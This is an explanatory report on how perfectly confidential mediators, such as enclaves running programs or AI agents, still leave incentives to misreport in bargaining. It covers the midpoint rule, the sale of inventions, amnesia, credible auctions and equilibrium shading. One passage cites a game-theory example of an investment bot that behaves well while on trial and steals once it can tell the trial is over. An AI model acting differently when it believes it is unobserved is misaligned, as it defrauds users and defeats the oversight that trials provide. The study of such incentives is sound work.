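# Incentive limits that remain when a mediator is perfectly confidential

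## What a perfectly confidential mediator does and does not guarantee

A confidential mediator is a third party, human or program, that receives private reports from the parties to a negotiation and reveals only the outcome its rule prescribes. Economists have long used such mediators in theoretical work, and hardware now on sale comes close enough to one that engineers propose using it for real negotiations, such as patent licensing or mergers. These negotiations commonly go wrong because a party withholds information the other side could exploit, or misstates its position to get better terms. Perfect confidentiality removes the fear of exposure, but it does not by itself prevent misstatement, since each party still decides what to tell the mediator.

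### A sale through a sealed program

Suppose a seller owns one good that a buyer might want, and each has an AI agent. Each agent sends a number to a program running in an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The program announces either a price, at which the good is sold, or "no deal". Neither side sees the other's number.

Each party has a private value, which is what the deal is worth to it and is known only to that party. For the buyer this is the most it would pay, and for the seller it is the cost of parting with the good, the least it would accept. The number an agent sends is its report, and nothing so far requires it to equal the private value. The rule, which economists call a mechanism, is the published mapping from reports to outcomes. Under the simple midpoint rule, the parties trade at the price halfway between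 their reports if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, and otherwise there is no deal. If a buyer with a value of 0.8 and a seller with a cost of 0.3 both report truthfully, they trade at 0.55 and each gains 0.25. Their combined gain of 0.5 is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. When positive, this difference is called the gains from trade, and the price only determines how the parties split it.

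To measure losses one needs a benchmark. Suppose that the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are independent, that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that both sides know this much about each other. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), the economists whose impossibility theorem governs trades of this kind, treated the uniform case as an application of their results. Trade is efficient when a deal happens exactly when *v* exceeds *c*, which by symmetry is half the time. For a given *v*, the cost lies below *v* with probability *v*, and when it does the gain averages *v*/2, so the expected gain is *v*²/2. Averaging over all values of *v* gives

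∫₀¹ (*v*²/2) d*v* = 1/6.

If the unit is a million dollars, efficient trade produces an average gain of about $167,000 per pair of traders, including the pairs who should not trade. The midpoint rule would achieve all of this gain if everyone told the truth.

Whether everyone would report truthfully depends on the equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each side, in which each plan is the best reply to the others. A plan specifies what a party reports for every private value it might have. For example, a party could plan to report its true value, or to report a tenth less. Four requirements recur in the analysis.

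- The honesty constraint: no party expects to gain by a false report when the others report truthfully. Economists call this incentive compatibility. The word "expects" matters, because a lie may pay against one opponent and wreck the deal with another, and only the average counts.
- The participation constraint, or individual rationality: no party, knowing its private value, expects to do worse than by staying out.
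- The obedience constraint: each party wants to follow the mediator's recommendation when nobody can force it to.
- Budget balance: the mediator pays out no more than it takes in. The midpoint rule meets this automatically, since the seller receives what the buyer pays. A rule that charged the buyer 0.3 and paid the seller 0.8 would need 0.5 from somewhere else.

### How an enclave works

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a program normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. Enclaves, also known as trusted execution environments, use hardware to protect data while it is being used. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys the current designs. Intel's SGX isolates selected parts of an application, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's H100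 extends the protection to the graphics processors that run large models.

A distant party cannot see what the machine is running, so it needs attestation as well as isolation. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the program and signs it. Before sending their reports, the buyer's and seller's agents each check the signature, compare the fingerprint with that of the program both sides agreed on, and confirm that the platform is genuine and up to date.

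The mediator then releases only the result. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) give pseudocode for a program that runs the negotiation, returns the contract if there is a deal, and returns nothing otherwise. On a server that keeps logs, by contrast, both sides end up with every message their agents exchanged, including bids, whether or not they reached a deal.

Cryptography can provide the same confidentiality without a trusted chip, by letting parties compute jointly on data that none of them can read. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of such methods at two to four orders of magnitude, which is too much for interactive use of large language models. The overhead hardly matters for a formula as short as the midpoint rule, and the incentives are the same whether the mediator relies on a chip or on cryptography.

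### Four guarantees

A party that asks whether it can trust the mediator may be asking whether its report will stay secret, whether the mediator will follow the rule, whether the outcome will take effect, or whether the other side's report is true. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar list for data sharing in general: privacy of inputs, privacy of outputs, verification of inputs, verification of outputs, and who may change the arrangement.

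When inputs are secret, nobody learns more about a report than the outcome reveals, but the outcome can reveal a lot. If the price is the midpoint of the two reports, a buyer who reported 0.8 and hears a price of 0.55 can double the price and subtract its own report to get the seller's 0.3. A buyer who reported 0.4 and hears "no deal" knows that the seller asked for more than 0.4. A price fixed in advance would reveal less, since from a deal at 0.5 the buyer learns only that the seller accepted 0.5. How much stays secret therefore depends on the pricing rule as well as on the hardware.

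Fidelity means that the mediator announces the outcome that the rule assigns to the reports. Attestation gives good assurance of this when the rule is an explicit formula. The assurance is weaker when the mediator is a language model, because attestation certifies which model and prompt are running but not what the model will conclude. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose models as trusted third parties. They grant that their guarantees are heuristic, because human language is too imprecise to always translate a task into an exact function.

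When everything at stake is digital, a software mediator can carry out the outcome as well as announce it. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes an arrangement for selling inventions in which a program releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller once both agents accept. An enclave cannot hand over a house or withdraw an army, so in such cases the mediator can only announce the outcome, and carrying it out depends on a court or the parties' own interest.

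Input verification means that the mediator can test a report against evidence. Attestation does not provide this, because it confirms only which program is running, not whether the numbers that agents send are true. A seller whose cost is 0.3 can report 0.5, and the enclave will keep the 0.5 secret and apply the rule to it correctly.

Discussions of AI mediators often set this last guarantee aside, sometimes openly. In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, Schneier (2025) imagines two people who want to know which of them earns more without disclosing their incomes. He stipulates in a parenthesis that both want the true answer, so neither has a reason to lie. Shumailov and colleagues consider the same puzzle with wealth instead of income. They aim to ensure that the output is the agreed function of the parties' data and that no party learns another's data, but they check the inputs only for being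 32-bit integers. Trask and colleagues judge input verification probably unnecessary in their example of household energy meters, because nobody there has an incentive to poison the data. Buyers and sellers do have an incentive to misreport, so a sale is the harder case.

### Which guarantees to take for granted

From here on, this report assumes that secrecy and fidelity are perfect and that both parties know it, so that any remaining loss is one that better chips will not repair. Real enclaves fall short of this. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, names hardware auditability as the biggest problem. Stephenson and colleagues concede that enclaves are "not perfectly secure" and suggest splitting a secret among enclaves from several providers so that a breach of one does not expose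 it.

The assumption that every party correctly understands the mediator is also an idealisation, at least when language models act for the parties. Bottazzi and Park had ten models play a seller's agent answering an investor's questions about an invention, and a judge model scored from 0 to 1 how much each reply disclosed. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described no enclave and 0.45 when it claimed one without proof. Adding a valid attestation raised the average only to 0.47, though individual models moved sharply in both directions, and a failed attestation cut it to 0.09. The figures are rough because the attestations were simulated and disclosure is an indirect measure of belief. Still, the agents disclosed almost as much on average after an unproven claim of safety as after a valid attestation, so a theory that relies on this assumption does not describe them well.

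The other two guarantees vary with the question.

| Question | Can the mediator carry out the outcome? | Can it check reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling an idea that the buyer might steal | Yes | Yes: the buyer's agent inspects the idea inside the enclave |
| Why a trader misreports its private value | Yes | No |
| Which outcomes any mediator can bring about | Both cases | No |
| How much trade private values prevent | Yes | No |
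| What early commitment or a subsidy recovers | Yes | No |
| What evidence about the reports adds | Yes | Yes, fully or in part |
| Conflicts in which nobody can compel the parties | No | No |
| How people and AI agents behave in experiments | Varies | Varies |

### The hope and its weak point

Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, hopes in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* that sufficiently secure AI would let people "share sensitive information with trusted intermediaries without fear of broader disclosure" and so coordinate on matters now too sensitive to discuss. Bottazzi and Park make a stronger claim about the sale of inventions, that the enclave makes full disclosure the rational strategy for the inventor's agent. Extended to bargaining in general, the idea is that a party can tell an enclave its true position without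 putting itself at a disadvantage, because a failed negotiation leaves the other side with nothing it can use.

Perfect confidentiality removes only one of the two ways that revealing private information to a mediator can hurt a party. It prevents the other side from later using the information against them, except for what the outcome itself reveals. But the mediator's rule still uses the report to set the price, so an honest report can lead to a worse deal. Under the midpoint rule, a buyer who truthfully reports a value of 0.8 pays more than if they had claimed 0.6, provided both reports lead to a deal.

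*Sealed Trade Protocol*, a self-published white paper by Nagafuchi, is the proposal closest to the running example. It describes buyers' and sellers' agents that negotiate in an enclave, which releases only an agreement or "no deal". The settlement software exists, but the agents do not yet. Each principal signs the limits within which its agent may bargain. A buyer whose true maximum is $100,000 can sign for $80,000, just as it might have opened low in person, and Nagafuchi accepts that Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result applies to signing limits as much as to open haggling. The protocol hides the course of the bargaining, meaning the intermediate offers, the number of rounds and how quickly an agent gave way.

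## Selling an idea without giving it away: what secrecy and commitment repair

An inventor who explains an invention to a buyer has already given it away, but one who refuses to explain it is asking the buyer to pay for something the buyer cannot judge. Economists call this the disclosure paradox and credit it to Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A confidential mediator can solve this problem almost completely, but secrecy alone is not enough.

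The paradox leads to hold-up, in which one party gives away something it cannot take back and the other then exploits the first party's weaker position. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. Once he had shown it to the officials in charge of the reward, they kept changing the conditions, and he waited some forty years for his money. Inventors who expect this treatment keep their inventions secret. Patents and non-disclosure agreements help only after the misuse has happened, and the inventor must first detect and prove it.

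In a model without any property rights, Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and Inventions*, found that an inventor with little wealth can still expect a sizable share of the invention's market value. A buyer who has learned the secret still has a reason to pay, because the inventor could otherwise tell the buyer's competitors, but this protects the inventor only if such competitors exist.

### The NDAI model, step by step

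Stephenson and colleagues' arrangement for selling inventions is based on a model with one seller and one buyer. The idea is worth ω to the buyer, but only the seller knows ω, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller who develops the idea alone gets α₀ω, where α₀ is a fraction that both sides know. If α₀ is 0.5 and ω is 0.8, the seller gets 0.4 by working alone, and the gains from trade are the remaining 0.4.

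Without protection, the seller can disclose as much of the idea as it likes. If it discloses a part worth 0.6, a buyer who pays a price *P* ends up with 0.6 − *P*, while a buyer who takes the idea without paying gets the full 0.6. The buyer therefore never pays. The seller foresees this and discloses nothing, so the seller gets α₀ω and the buyer gets zero. When α₀ is 0.5, half the average idea's value is lost.

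With an enclave, the sale goes as follows.

1. Each side decides whether to delegate to an agent inside the enclave. If either refuses, both are back in the unprotected situation.
2. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the idea.
3. The seller's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent, which works out ω, and the two bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the program sends the idea to the buyer and the money to the seller. If either exits, the program deletes the session.

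For the bargaining, Stephenson and colleagues use the Nash solution, a standard formula in which the parties choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Write *u*ₛ for the seller's payoff and *u*ᵦ for the buyer's. The agents then maximise

(*u*ₛ − α₀ω) × *u*ᵦ, subject to *u*ₛ + *u*ᵦ = ω.

The solution divides the gains from trade equally, so each side gains (1 − α₀)ω/2. The seller could have had α₀ω anyway, so the price is θω, where θ = (1 + α₀)/2. With α₀ = 0.5, the seller's share θ is 0.75, so the idea worth 0.8 sells for 0.6 and both parties are 0.2 better off. Because the seller receives a fixed share of the value of whatever it discloses, it does best by disclosing everything. The main theorem is that full disclosure at the price θω is the only equilibrium, and that both sides strictly prefer it to having no enclave.

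The theorem holds for ideas worth up to a security bound, Φ. A seller whose idea is worth more discloses only Φ's worth of it. If secrecy is perfect, there is no bound. Stephenson and colleagues estimate Φ for a secret split among five enclave providers, any three of whom could collude to rebuild it. They put the chance of catching the colluders at about 4.4% and the penalty at $7.5 billion per provider, and conclude that the arrangement can protect a secret worth about $1 billion. Both inputs are guesses, as they largely acknowledge. The 4.4% assumes that a conspiracy is easier to detect than three separate breaches, and without that assumption the same formula gives about $340 million.

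### Agents that misjudge the price

Real agents make mistakes, so Stephenson and colleagues also let the buyer's agent miss the target price θω by a random error, equally likely to fall anywhere between −*E* and *E*. The seller's agent rejects any offer below θω, so the deal fails whenever the error is negative. Positive errors make the buyer overpay, but a budget equal to θ, the price of the best possible idea, limits how much. At θ = 0.6, a buyer without a budget loses money on average once *E* exceeds 0.4, while a buyer with one stays in profit until *E* reaches 0.6.

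The cap has less effect when the seller has a stronger position. At θ = 0.75 (α₀ = 0.5), the same calculation gives limits of 0.25 without the cap and about 0.29 with it. For the largest errors in the model, where *E* = 2θ, the buyer's average payoff is (6 − 11θ)/24. This is positive only if θ < 6/11, or equivalently α₀ < 1/11, which means the seller can do very little without the buyer.

Stephenson and colleagues claim that caps and acceptance thresholds "preserve most of the efficiency gains". But in their model, half of all deals fail however small the errors are, because half of the errors are negative and the seller's agent tolerates none of those. A buyer whose agent makes small errors can avoid most of these failures by telling it to aim slightly high. When errors are large and θ is above one half, as it always is here, their calculation implies that aiming a little high costs the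 buyer more than the rescued deals are worth.

### Why nobody in the model can profit from lying

In this model, a seller cannot make the buyer overestimate its idea, because the buyer's agent examines the idea directly. Stephenson and colleagues note in a footnote that a seller whose idea is worth ω can disclose at most ω. Disclosing less only lowers the seller's price. In terms of the four guarantees, the mediator has input verification, and the seller's honesty constraint holds automatically.

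The buyer has nothing to lie about, because the idea is worth ω to it and the buyer's agent sees ω. The model leaves out how well the idea fits the buyer's other products and how badly the buyer needs it. It also doesn't include ideas that should stay with the seller. Every idea is worth more to the buyer, and both sides know this in advance.

Small changes bring back the incentive to misreport. Suppose only the seller knows α₀, because only the seller knows its other offers. A seller whose true α₀ is 0.5 could claim 0.7, raising its share from 0.75 to 0.85. The buyer would still accept, since 0.15 of the idea's value is better than nothing. The buyer's agent could not learn what other investors had offered by studying the invention. A buyer with private information about its own needs would likewise be tempted to understate them, as buyers do in an ordinary sale. So the theorem establishes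 that an enclave removes the risk of theft, but it does not test the honesty constraints.

The quality of the inspection also matters. Cryptographers can prove that a secret object has some property without revealing the object, but Stephenson and colleagues point out that the buyer then has to think of the right properties to ask about. In their example, a buyer receives proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, expects a forklift, and gets an elephant. A competent agent that sees the whole idea avoids this problem. But if a seller could build a fake invention that the agent mistakes for a real one, sellers could again overstate what they have.

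### A budget cap as a bargaining weapon

The budget that protects the buyer from its agent's mistakes can also change the price. In an appendix, Stephenson and colleagues remark that a tight budget might act as a commitment to pay less, though they do not work out an example.

Suppose for now that α₀ = 0.5 and sellers always disclose everything. With a generous budget, the buyer pays 0.75ω and keeps 0.25ω, which averages 1/8. If the buyer instead caps its agent's budget at 0.5, nothing changes for ideas worth up to 2/3, because 0.75ω is within the budget. These ideas contribute 1/18 to the buyer's expected payoff. For better ideas, the price is 0.5 and the buyer keeps ω − 0.5, which contributes 1/9. The total is 1/6, a third more than before. No deal is lost, since even the seller of the best idea could get only 0.5 alone. The buyer's best cap is 0.5, because a lower one would drive away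 the sellers with the best ideas and a higher one would pay them more.

The cap works because the buyer cannot raise it later. A person who announces a limit of 0.5 and then sees an idea worth 0.9 will be tempted to go higher, and the seller knows it, but an agent with a fixed budget and no way to contact its principal cannot. The enclave that protects the seller from theft also lets the buyer push down the price, and the theorem's claim that no deviation is profitable depends on what sellers can do in response.

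Stephenson and colleagues reply that sellers can disclose less. Consider a seller whose idea is worth 1 and who faces a cap of 0.5. If it discloses everything, it gets 0.5. If it discloses only two-thirds, the Nash price is still 0.5, and developing the remaining third alone adds 1/6. Every seller with an idea worth more than 2/3 does best by stopping at 2/3, and the buyer's expected payoff drops to 1/9, below the 1/8 it would get without a cap.

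| With α₀ = 0.5 | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| No enclave | 0 | 0 |
| Enclave, generous budget | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Cap of 0.5, sellers disclose everything | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Cap of 0.5, sellers hold part back | 1/9 | 1/9 |

The reply is sound for ideas that come in pieces, such as a portfolio of techniques. It fails for a single chemical formula, since nobody can usefully sell two-thirds of one. The owner of such an idea takes the 0.5 rather than work alone. Stephenson and colleagues also suggest making the buyer reveal its budget inside the enclave. That would reveal the cap but not remove it, unless the rule also let the seller's agent refuse to bargain under a cap. The seller could also commit by instructing its agent to refuse anything below 0.75ω. If both sides commit, ideas worth more than 2/3 go unsold and the buyer's expected gain falls to 1/18.

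### Agents that can forget

In a failed negotiation, the buyer's agent learns a secret, uses it to make a decision, and then forgets it, which no human negotiator can do. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, treat this ability as a general tool. Game theorists normally assume perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. Schlegel and Sun add a hypothetical pill that makes a player forget selected events. Its real-world counterpart is a program in an enclave.

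They describe a game as a tree of possible moves and group the positions that a player cannot tell apart. Taking the pill merges some of these groups. They assume that the other players see the player take the pill, that the player remembers taking it, that it can never recover what it forgets, that it can use the pill only once, and that forgetting does not itself reduce its payoff. The first assumption matters most, because forgetting in secret would not reassure the other players. In an enclave, attestation makes the forgetting visible to them.

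The first application is Arrow's paradox. The buyer pays into escrow, inspects the information, and then either keeps the information or takes the amnesia pill and gets the money back. The same reasoning applies to any information that a party would share for one purpose but fears the other side will use for another. Two countries could let each other's generals inspect their arsenals, settle a dispute based on what the generals saw, and have the generals forget the details before either country could use those details to plan an attack.

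Forgetting can also help a party that has no secrets to protect. In one example, a carpet seller asks $10,000 and a buyer offers $4,000. Each might be a stubborn type who never moves, so each pretends to be one and waits for the other to give in, which wastes time for both. If the buyer visibly takes a pill that makes it lose track of how long it has waited, further waiting won't make it give in. The seller sees this and gives in at once. This ends the delay, but the buyer gets all the benefit of the lower price. Schlegel and Sun construct this outcome only for the case where one side has the pill.

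In a related result, *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) proves that giving one player perfect recall can make every player worse off, including that player. In the paper's example, a customer tries an investment bot for free before trusting it with her money. A bot that remembers whether the trial is over will behave well during the trial and steal afterwards, so the customer never signs up. If the bot cannot tell the two stages apart, it behaves well throughout, because stealing could expose it during the trial, and both profit.

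None of this prevents false statements. Schlegel and Sun's remedies for secrecy work because one side can inspect something, such as a document or an arsenal, and forgetting makes the other side willing to allow the inspection. In *Redesigning Disclosure Norms for AI-Mediated Commercial Negotiations*, Pelled and Naftali Ben-Zion (2026) go further and propose that parties to commercial contracts give private information to an AI that drafts the terms. The AI would keep some of this information to itself and share some with the other side only when the contract takes effect. They argue that this would pre-empt strategic withholding and so maximise the parties' joint surplus. That may hold for parties who fear that the other side will walk away with what it learned, but not for those who withhold to get better terms, since what they tell the AI can still affect the terms it writes.

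### Keeping the mediator to its rule

So far the mediator has had no interests of its own, but human intermediaries do, and one that sees everyone's secrets is well placed to cheat. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidders lose nothing by bidding what the item is worth to them. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) describes how the auctioneer can abuse this. If someone bids $100 and the next bid is $60, the auctioneer can charge $99 and claim that there was a bid of $99. The winner cannot tell, because a real $99 bid would have looked the same. The paper calls a deviation "safe" if what each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, and it calls a mechanism credible if the auctioneer prefers following the rules to any safe deviation.

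The same trick works on a sale between two parties. Their example is a middleman who passes the seller's price to the buyer for a 10% commission, but can quote a higher price and keep the difference. Under the midpoint rule, if the buyer again reports 0.8 and the seller 0.3, a dishonest mediator can tell the buyer that the price is 0.7 and the seller that it is 0.4. The buyer infers that the seller reported 0.6, the seller infers that the buyer reported 0.5, and the mediator keeps 0.3.

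Akbarpour and Li prove that, because of this problem, a revenue-maximising auction in which only the winner pays cannot be sealed-bid, credible and safe for truthful bidders all at once. The first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, gives up truthful bidding, and the ascending auction gives up the single sealed round. Bidders also seem to respond to the risk that the seller will cheat. Dianat and Freer (2021), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, ran laboratory auctions in which a human seller kept the revenue and could, in some versions, determine the outcome. When the seller could cheat, most bids fell between the theoretical predictions for a first-price auction and for an honest second-price one.

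Provable code removes the conflict, because the trilemma assumes that the auctioneer can depart from the rule unseen. If bidders check that the enclave is running a second-price auction, they can bid truthfully in one sealed round. Cryptography can achieve most of this without special hardware. In *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, Ferreira and Weinberg (2020) have each bidder first send a commitment, which fixes the bid but hides it, and reveal the bid only after everyone has received all the commitments. The auctioneer can still plant fake bidders and reveal only the bids that help it, so the scheme fines anyone who fails to reveal a bid and pays the fine to the winner. They show that a large enough fine deters cheating if very high valuations are rare enough, but that for some other distributions no fine is enough. An enclave does not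 need the fine, since its program counts every bid it receives. A seller can still submit a fake bid, but without seeing the others, so the fake bid has the same effect as a minimum price.

A program can enforce commitments only about what happens inside it. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) points out that a seller who announces a final price can return later with a different offer, under an alias or through a delegate. Likewise, even if a mediator in an enclave proves that it followed its rule, the seller can still open another session after a "no deal", and a buyer who expects this will bargain differently in the first session.

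### What the outcome still gives away

A buyer still learns something from "no deal", as it did under the midpoint rule. Bottazzi and Park list the information released after a failed negotiation as zero, which is right only about the transcript. Suppose α₀ = 0.5, the seller's idea is indivisible, and the buyer has capped its agent at 0.4. The seller refuses if it could get more than 0.4 alone, which means its idea is worth more than 0.8. The buyer knows its own cap, so it learns from the refusal that the seller holds one of the best fifth of ideas, worth 0.9 on average, compared with the 0.5 it could have expected before the negotiation. The program has deleted the idea, but the buyer may now put its own researchers on the same problem.

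Stephenson and colleagues note that proving even one property of an idea can also reveal useful information. During the Second World War, for example, just knowing that someone had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends. Even approaching a potential seller can reveal something. Schlegel and Sun quote the saying that if an oil company wants to buy your house, there is oil underneath.

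A deal also reveals information, sometimes to outsiders. Anyone who knows that α₀ is 0.5 and sees a price of 0.6 in the buyer's accounts can divide by 0.75 and conclude that the idea is worth 0.8. Repeated sessions reveal more than single ones. If a seller's agent accepts any price above the seller's cost and the buyer may open unlimited sessions, the buyer can offer 0.05, then 0.10, and so on until the agent accepts, paying at most 0.05 more than that cost. Programs that run exactly once and then destroy their secrets would prevent this, but only if the buyer cannot return under another name.

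A party may refuse a deal it would otherwise accept if it expects the other side to learn from the outcome. Schlegel and Sun give an example, credited to Wei Dai, of a shop that meets the same customer on two days. The customer wants one item a day and would pay up to the same amount each day. The shop knows only that this amount is between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers the customer, it charges 0.3 on the first day. On the second day it charges 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. A customer who would pay 0.5 doesn't buy on the first day, because buying would double the next day's price. Only customers who would pay at least 0.6 buy on the first day, and the shop earns 0.45 on average. If the shop can credibly forget who came in, it charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average.

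With the same figures, forgetting is better for the shop but worse for the customer, whose average gain is 0.325 when the shop remembers and 0.25 when it forgets. The total gain also falls slightly, from 0.775 to 0.75, so credible forgetting raises the shop's revenue here but lowers overall efficiency.

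## Why a party lies to an honest and silent mediator

In an ordinary sale, unlike the sale of an invention, the mediator has nothing to inspect and must rely on the two parties' reports. No document proves how much a buyer would pay for a house or how little the seller would accept. The midpoint rule, which sets the price halfway between the two reports, shows how much a party can gain by misstating its own number and how much the two sides together lose when they lie.

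### What a buyer gains by reporting less

Take the uniform case again, with *v* and *c* spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose that the seller reports truthfully. A buyer who reports *r* gets a deal whenever the seller's cost is below *r*, which happens with probability *r*. In those cases the cost averages *r*/2, so the price averages 3*r*/4, and the buyer's expected gain is

*r* × (*v* − 3*r*/4).

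A buyer who reports honestly (*r* = *v*) expects a gain of *v*²/4. The best report is two thirds of *v*, which raises the expected gain by a third, to *v*²/3. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.6 who reports it honestly gets a deal 60% of the time at an average price of 0.45, for an expected gain of 0.09. If the buyer reports 0.4 instead, the chance of a deal falls to 40%, but the average price falls to 0.30 and the expected gain rises to 0.12.

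A buyer always gains from some shading, because the deals it loses by reporting slightly less are nearly worthless to it. If it lowers its report from its true value of 0.6 to 0.58, it loses only the sellers whose costs lie between those numbers. Each of those deals would have earned it about 0.01, but it now saves 0.01 on every other deal.

The buyer's gain comes at the seller's expense. If both sides are honest, each expects a gain of 1/12 (about 0.083) before learning its private value. If only the buyer understates its value, the buyer expects 1/9 (0.111) and the seller 1/27 (0.037). A seller who suspects this will ask for more than its cost.

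### When both sides shade

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed the game in which a buyer and a seller strategically submit sealed offers. When private values are uniformly distributed, there is an equilibrium in which each side's offer is a linear function of its private value.

To find it, let *L* be the lowest report any seller makes, and suppose that sellers' reports are spread evenly from *L* upwards. A buyer who reports *r* then gets a deal with a probability proportional to *r* − *L*, at an average price of (3*r* + *L*)/4. The buyer therefore maximises

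(*r* − *L*) × (*v* − (3*r* + *L*)/4),

and the best report is 2*v*/3 + *L*/3. By the same reasoning, if *H* is the highest report any buyer makes, a seller does best to report 2*c*/3 + *H*/3. The lowest report comes from a seller with no cost, so *L* = *H*/3. The highest comes from a buyer whose value is 1, so *H* = 2/3 + *L*/3. Solving the two equations gives *L* = 1/4 and *H* = 3/4, and hence the two plans:

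- buyer: 2*v*/3 + 1/12
- seller: 2*c*/3 + 1/4

The buyer from the opening example, with a value of 0.8, now reports 0.617, and the seller, with a cost of 0.3, reports 0.45. They trade at 0.533 instead of 0.55. The two lies nearly cancel, and the pair's combined gain is unchanged.

Pairs whose values are closer together do worse. Suppose a buyer has a value of 0.6 and a seller has a cost of 0.4. Each would gain 0.1 at a price of 0.5, but the buyer reports 0.483 and the seller reports 0.517, so the program announces "no deal". With these plans, the buyer's report is at least as high as the seller's only if *v* − *c* is at least 1/4, so pairs with smaller gains don't trade.

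Trade therefore happens in 9/32 of cases (28%) instead of half. A gap of size *x* between value and cost has density 1 − *x*, so the expected gain is

∫ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x*, taken from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64.

Efficient trade would yield an average gain of 1/6 per pair, and shading loses 5/32 of that, or about 16%. If one unit is a million dollars, the average pair gains about $141,000 instead of $167,000. Shading prevents 44% of the deals worth making, but these would have been worth only 0.12 on average, compared with 0.5 for completed deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no budget-balanced rule that parties join voluntarily yields more in this case, so replacing the midpoint formula with another such rule would not reduce the loss.

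In this equilibrium, a buyer who hears a price of 0.533 can work out that the seller reported 0.45 and, knowing the seller's plan, that its cost is 0.3. The seller still pads its report because the program computes the price from the report itself, not from the cost it implies. If the seller had reported 0.3, the price would have been 0.458. More generally, a seller with a cost of 0.4 who faces a shading buyer expects to gain 0.061 by padding its report and 0.046 by reporting truthfully.

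Each side expects 0.070 in equilibrium and would expect 0.083 if both stopped shading and reported honestly. But a promise to report honestly does little when the program cannot check reports. There is also little reason to expect AI agents to be too naive to shade. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), the most successful model in a tournament of 15,000 open negotiations opened far above cost.

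### Could the program correct for the shading?

If everyone knows the shading formula, the program could reverse it. It would calculate the buyer's value of 0.6 from the reported 0.483, calculate the seller's cost of 0.4 in the same way, and let them trade at 0.5.

The parties inspect the program before they send anything, so they know that it will correct their numbers. The buyer wants the program to work with 0.483, the buyer's best number under the midpoint rule, and can still get this by sending 0.406. The seller likewise sends 0.594. The program corrects these to 0.483 and 0.517 and announces "no deal". The parties shade more, by just enough to undo the correction, so the total gain is again 9/64. They would respond to a second layer of correction in the same way.

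A more modest idea is to allow a deal when the reports narrowly miss each other. Some dispute-resolution platforms do something like this, according to the registration of an experiment called *Online Dispute Resolution*, in which a platform will be able to recommend a compromise in some cases where the parties' requests are incompatible. Suppose the enclave enforces a deal at the midpoint whenever the seller's report exceeds the buyer's by no more than 0.1. If the parties reported as before, the pair with 0.483 and 0.517 would trade. But this rule is equivalent to adding 0.05 to the buyer's report, subtracting 0.05 from the seller's, and applying the ordinary midpoint rule. Buyers therefore report 0.05 less and sellers 0.05 more, so the pair reports 0.433 and 0.567. The gap is now about 0.13, which is over the 0.1 limit, so they don't trade.

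The program can make the parties honest by shading their numbers for them. It takes their true numbers, lets them trade only if *v* − *c* is at least 1/4, and sets the price at (*v* + *c*)/3 + 1/6, which is the price their padded reports would have produced. A party then has no reason to lie, because the program already applies the lie that the party would have chosen. (The revelation principle, a general result about mediators, extends this method to any equilibrium of any rule.) But the outcomes are the same as before. If the buyer's value is 0.6 and the seller's cost is 0.4, the program must still refuse the deal, even though both parties would gain from it. If it made an exception, a buyer with a value of 0.9 could profit by posing as one with a value of 0.6.

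### Better and worse equilibria

The linear plans are only one way to play the midpoint rule. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two uncountable families of equilibria for the uniform case. Their efficiency ranges from zero to the best any rule could achieve.

In the worst equilibrium, no one ever trades. Every seller reports a cost of 1 and every buyer reports a value of 0, whatever their true cost or value. A buyer could get a deal only by reporting 1 and paying 1, which is no better than not trading. A seller also gains nothing by reporting less than 1, because every buyer reports 0.

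In another set of equilibria, the parties' reports follow steps instead of straight lines. Suppose the parties expect a price of 0.5. Buyers with values of at least 0.5 report exactly 0.5 and the others report 0, while sellers with costs of at most 0.5 report exactly 0.5 and the others report 1. A buyer who reports more than 0.5 only pays more, and one who reports less loses the deal, so no one gains by changing their report. The same holds for any other expected price *p*, and the total gain is then *p*(1 − *p*)/2, which approaches 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

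An enclave can prove which program it runs, but not which equilibrium the other side has in mind. The 1989 paper describes this as discouraging for practical use, but suggests that the mechanism might still work in practice if real bargainers keep to linear plans. There is some evidence that they do. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade, and their bids were qualitatively consistent with the linear equilibrium. In *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), which gave each subject 50 rounds, bids and asks agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's piecewise linear solution. So 9/64, the midpoint rule's best case, is also a reasonable estimate of what it delivers, at least for practised players who know the distribution of values.

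### A price that nobody can move

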